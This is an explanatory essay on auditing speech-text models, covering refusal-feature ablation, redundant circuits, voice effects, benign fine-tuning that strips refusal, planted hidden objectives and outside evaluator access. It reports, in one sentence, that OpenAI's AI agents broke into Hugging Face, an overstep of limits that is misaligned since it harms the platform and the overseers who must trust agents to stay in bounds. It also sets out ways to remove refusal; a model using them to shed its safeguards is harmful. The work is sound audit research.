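A blind test measures how often auditors find a planted behaviour. Before relying on an audit of a real speech-text model, people also need to ask whether its findings concern the right behaviour, apply to real voices and will still hold after the model's next update. Recent experiments on speech and text models show how an audit can go wrong on each point.

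### Changing one behaviour and little else

If refusals disappear when an auditor removes a feature, the feature may control refusal, or removing it may have damaged the model. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) looked for ways to tell these explanations apart in four text models. They removed sparse-autoencoder features aligned with refusal, then gave the models harmful requests that the models had previously refused. For comparison, they steered the models away from refusal along a single direction.

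The researchers compared changes of equal size, reasoning that a more precise method should need a smaller change to get the same effect. They counted a harmful answer only if it was coherent. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the sparse features at first seemed more precise, producing 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers than steering. But they had spread the steering over every layer while concentrating the feature removal in layer 20. When they steered only at layer 20, the result reversed.

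| Size of change | Removing sparse features | Steering at layer 20 | Steering with the removed features' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.20 | 16.3 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| 0.31 | 20.9 | 49.6 | 41.4 |

*Coherent harmful answers in per cent. Size is relative to the length of the activation. The last column uses only the part of the refusal direction that the removed features can express.*

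Sparse features kept a large advantage in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but on those models the researchers compared them only with steering in every layer. The fairer comparison might reverse those results too.

The side effects of removing features are easy to miss. Removing 1,600 random features from Gemma 2 9B hardly changed its general knowledge or its refusals of harmless requests, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70 to 38 per cent. After refusal-related features were removed from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, one AI judge labelled 47.7 per cent of replies harmful, while a second, which checked whether the reply did what the user had asked, labelled 0.8 per cent harmful.

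An audit of a speech-text model should also check that the model still understands speech, since a model that misunderstands a request may stop refusing it. The choice of comparison requests also affects the result. The effect of Foo and Lee's refusal direction shrank by three quarters when natural harmless requests replaced the templates. A convincing result needs well-matched requests and a control change of the same size at the same layer.

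### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a precise intervention may reveal only one of several ways a model can produce a behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could supply the right name with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

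The two circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each gets every answer right. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections had appeared in every circuit.

Some of this variety probably comes from the search itself. Setting most of a model's connections to zero puts the model in an unnatural state, and the search may find circuits that work only in that state. With another search method, all the circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections when the researchers set the removed connections to zero, and 29 per cent when they used activations from other inputs instead. Even with the second approach, most connections were not shared by all the circuits.

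The study also shows why ablating components one at a time can mislead. The researchers found three connections that could complete 86.7 per cent of the sentences by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Chen, Jin and colleagues emphasise that no single connection is indispensable, but the drop after two removals suggests that the three matter as a group.

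Suppose an auditor finds a circuit through which a speaker's accent affects hiring recommendations, and the developer disables it. Accent might still affect the recommendations through another circuit, so the auditor should repeat the search from different starting points and remove components in combination. After the repair, the auditor should also play the model matched recordings in different accents to see whether its recommendations still differ.

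### Synthetic voices and real callers

Most of the interventions on speech-text models used synthetic voices, which can read hundreds of matched requests in exactly the same way. It is unclear how well the results apply to human speech. VoxSafeBench's average scores barely changed when adults re-recorded part of the benchmark, which is encouraging for tests of a model's replies. Readings of a model's internals may transfer less well. Sternberg and colleagues' latent lens recovered far fewer words from natural speech than from synthetic prompts, although the two sets also differed in content.

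*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) found signs that the synthetic voice can dominate a comparison between recordings. The paper measured the similarity of harmless and harmful recordings using the output of Whisper's encoder, averaged over each recording. A synthetic recording of a question about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chilli paste, had a distance of 0.000 from a recording of a request for help with insider trading, even though the two came from different speech synthesisers.

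Another encoder, more sensitive to voices and recording conditions, placed the harmful requests in a tight cluster away from the harmless questions. One synthesiser had produced all the harmful requests, while people had recorded the questions. The same people should record both sets so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the synthesiser.

An audit needs several speakers for each accent, because the number of speakers limits what even a large test can establish. Suppose a model fails only for certain voices, and an auditor plays it 3,000 recordings from ten randomly chosen people. For this kind of fault, the sample size is ten. If the test finds no failure, up to 26 per cent of voices could still trigger the fault, at 95 per cent confidence.

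Batra and colleagues found that noise can also stop relevant features from firing. Auditors should therefore repeat their interventions with the kinds of noise users will have around them, as well as checking that the replies stay the same.

The largest gap in the evidence is live conversation. None of the speech experiments discussed here examined activations while a person and a model were talking to each other. In live calls, people hesitate, interrupt and refer back to earlier remarks. An auditor could begin by replaying real calls to the model, with the callers' consent, and saving the activations. This would capture hesitation and noise, but not how callers react to what the model says.

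### Harmless training that undoes an audit

An audit can also become outdated through ordinary use, because companies often fine-tune open models, or train them further on their own data. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three speech-text models on harmless spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They left the audio encoder unchanged and adapted the backbone with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

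The main experiment drew on 6,083 factual questions recorded by speakers from 11 English accent regions. The questions were selected in several ways, including by how closely their words or sound resembled harmful requests. Each fine-tuned model was then played 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice, and a classifier judged the replies.

| Training questions | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
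|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Random quarter | 5.4 | 13.9 | 5.2 |
| Quarter with the closest words | 87.1 | 20.2 | 9.4 |
| Quarter with the closest sound | 34.6 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Quarter with the most distant words | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

*Harmful answers in per cent.*

The 87.1 per cent for Kimi-Audio is the worst result in the study. On a second set of harmful prompts, the same training raised its rate only from 14.2 to 26.3 per cent. The results vary erratically with the amount of training data. Training on a random half of the questions lowered Kimi-Audio's rate to 2.9 per cent, while training on a random three quarters raised it to 32.7 per cent. Repeated training runs would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

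The broader finding is better supported, because training on random questions made the other two models less safe at every amount tested. The damage therefore doesn't require carefully selected data. It does depend on which collection the questions come from, since Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to fewer than 2 per cent of the same requests after training on two other sets of questions. In an exploratory test, adding café noise to the most damaging Kimi-Audio training set reduced the rate of harmful answers from 87.1 to 1.0 per cent, and adding traffic noise reduced it to 18.5 per cent.

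Ordinary quality tests could easily miss the problem. One fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio answered 65.6 per cent of the harmful requests, but its score on a reasoning test dropped by only 5.3 points.

The researchers conclude that the models still detect harm but no longer refuse. To support this, they measured activations along a refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average activation along this direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the spoken questions with the closest words. Training on written versions of the same questions left it almost unchanged and slightly reduced harmful answers. The equivalent analysis of Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker, because the researchers computed its refusal direction by comparing 519 refused requests with the only one the model answered.

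A written instruction to refuse harmful requests lowered the rate of harmful answers to between 0 and 0.6 per cent, so the models could probably still detect harm, unless the instruction made them refuse almost everything. This is better evidence than the unchanged encoder. The encoder gives the backbone the same information about the sound, but that alone does not establish that the models still detect harm, because the backbone interprets the request and training changed the backbone.

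Developers should repeat the spoken tests and the important interventions after fine-tuning. Testing a version trained only on transcripts would not be enough, as Audio Flamingo 3 shows.

### Comparing a changed model with vetted ones

Repeating a full internal audit after every update would take a great deal of work. A reference feature atlas, which Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, developed for text models, could reduce it. An atlas is a sparse feature dictionary trained jointly on several models that researchers have already studied. They name its features once and reuse them for each new model:

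1. The auditor runs the reference models and the new model on the same text. The atlas turns the reference models' activations into a list of feature values, z.
2. The auditor fits a linear map D that predicts the new model's activation h from those values.
3. The auditor subtracts the prediction to get the residual, r = h − Dz, and trains a smaller dictionary on it.

The map shows how strongly the new model uses familiar features, while the residual may contain features that the reference models lack.

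Wu and Che tested the method by planting three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert, in Mistral and Qwen2.5. In all six runs, the top-ranked residual feature matched the planted objective. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th. Suppressing six directions from the residual dictionary eliminated the planted behaviour.

However, this task was easier than a real audit. The ranking compared transcripts that displayed the planted objective with transcripts that did not, and an auditor who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour can't make that comparison. A large residual is also weak evidence of a problem, because the atlas left 53 per cent of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained even when Qwen was a reference model, and 73 per cent when it was not.

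Using the audited original as the reference for a fine-tuned speech-text model could miss the damage that Roh and colleagues found. That damage is a loss of refusal, so it might appear as weaker use of a familiar feature and leave nothing suspicious in the residual. An atlas also treats any fault shared by all its reference models as normal, so if they all ignore a child's voice, a new model that does the same will not stand out.

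### How many misses and false alarms

As an illustration of miss rates, suppose an audit finds the hidden behaviour in all 30 models in a blind test. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The audit could therefore miss up to about 9.5 per cent of such models. To get this limit below 1 per cent, it would need a perfect score on 299 models. An Anthropic researcher correctly identified three saboteurs, but by the same calculation the miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent.

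The calculation treats every model as an independent case. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so it provides less evidence than 56 unrelated models would. A speech audit also needs a separate miss rate for each type of trigger. To show a rate below 1 per cent for each of spoken words, voices and background sounds, it would need 3 × 299 = 897 planted models and no misses.

False alarms matter most when hidden behaviours are rare. In a second hypothetical example, 1 per cent of 10,000 models hide a behaviour. The audit detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the clean models.

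| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8 per cent, are right. For models that both this audit and a second one with the same error rates flagged, the figure would rise to 45 per cent, but only if the two audits' mistakes were unrelated. Two auditors who used the same misleading probe would tend to make the same mistakes. A pass is more informative in this example, since it lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent.

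Nobody knows what share of real models hide a behaviour, so the 8 per cent is not a forecast. The error rates may also be worse for real behaviours than for planted ones. If the audit found 90 per cent of planted behaviours but only 30 per cent of real ones, a pass would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour only from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. The blind test would not reveal the gap between those two detection rates.

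### What outside evaluators can examine

Most of the speech experiments used open models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, announced wider access for outside evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

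The redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms in more detail.

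| Assessor | Main task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
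| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's task is the closest to the internal audits discussed here, but it is set up more to help OpenAI than to provide an independent verdict. None of the four tasks is specifically about voice models. Reuters mentions neither activations nor voice in its account of Anthropic's arrangement. Evaluators without access to the architecture would struggle to trace how sound affects a reply.

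Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessor groups seemed able to interview employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. The objection matters for a speech audit too, because employees may know which recordings caused problems during training.

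Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than their own.

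To audit a voice model, evaluators would need to play it their own recordings and to save and change activations in both the audio interface and the backbone. They would also need copies of the model in which to plant behaviours, since error rates measured on an open model may not apply to a closed one. If the product passes some requests to other models, they should test the whole system as well as the voice model.

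### Matching the evidence to the decision

An auditor may claim that a model represents a feature, uses it, behaves differently because of it, or lacks it. How much evidence the claim needs depends on how people intend to use it.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a test | A probe result, a named feature or an odd logit lens reading | A wasted test |
| Diagnose a fault | An intervention that corrects full replies to the recordings that failed, and works better than matched controls | A repair to the wrong part |
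| Support a release | Output tests and interventions on the final version with realistic speech, plus error rates from blind tests | An unsafe model reaches users |
| Certify absence | Very low miss rates for every plausible kind of trigger, on planted cases that resemble real ones | Users and regulators trust a false guarantee |

Weak evidence can be enough to suggest a test. A feature that seems to respond to children's voices is a good reason to record children and adults asking the same questions, even if the feature turns out to be mislabeled. Requiring a unique circuit or a measured miss rate at this stage would only discourage useful tests.

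To diagnose a fault, an auditor needs to explain particular failures. If a model gives a child instructions for using a power drill, but responds suitably when the auditor strengthens its representation of the speaker's age, the model probably had a usable signal that was too weak. The auditor would also have to check that the same change doesn't make the model treat adults as children. The diagnosis can be good enough to guide a repair even if other circuits contribute to the failure.

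In a release decision, internal evidence of a problem should carry more weight than a failure to find one. An alarm that is right only 8 per cent of the time can justify delaying a release for another test, but not abandoning the model. A pass should carry little weight until blind tests on speech have measured how often the audit misses a problem. Until then, the case for release has to rest mainly on output tests and on safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what it can do.

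No speech audit can yet certify that a model has no hidden behaviour. An auditor could make a narrower claim that names the exact model version, speakers and kinds of trigger tested, and gives the miss rate for each. A buyer could then see, for example, that the audit covered spoken trigger words but not background sounds.
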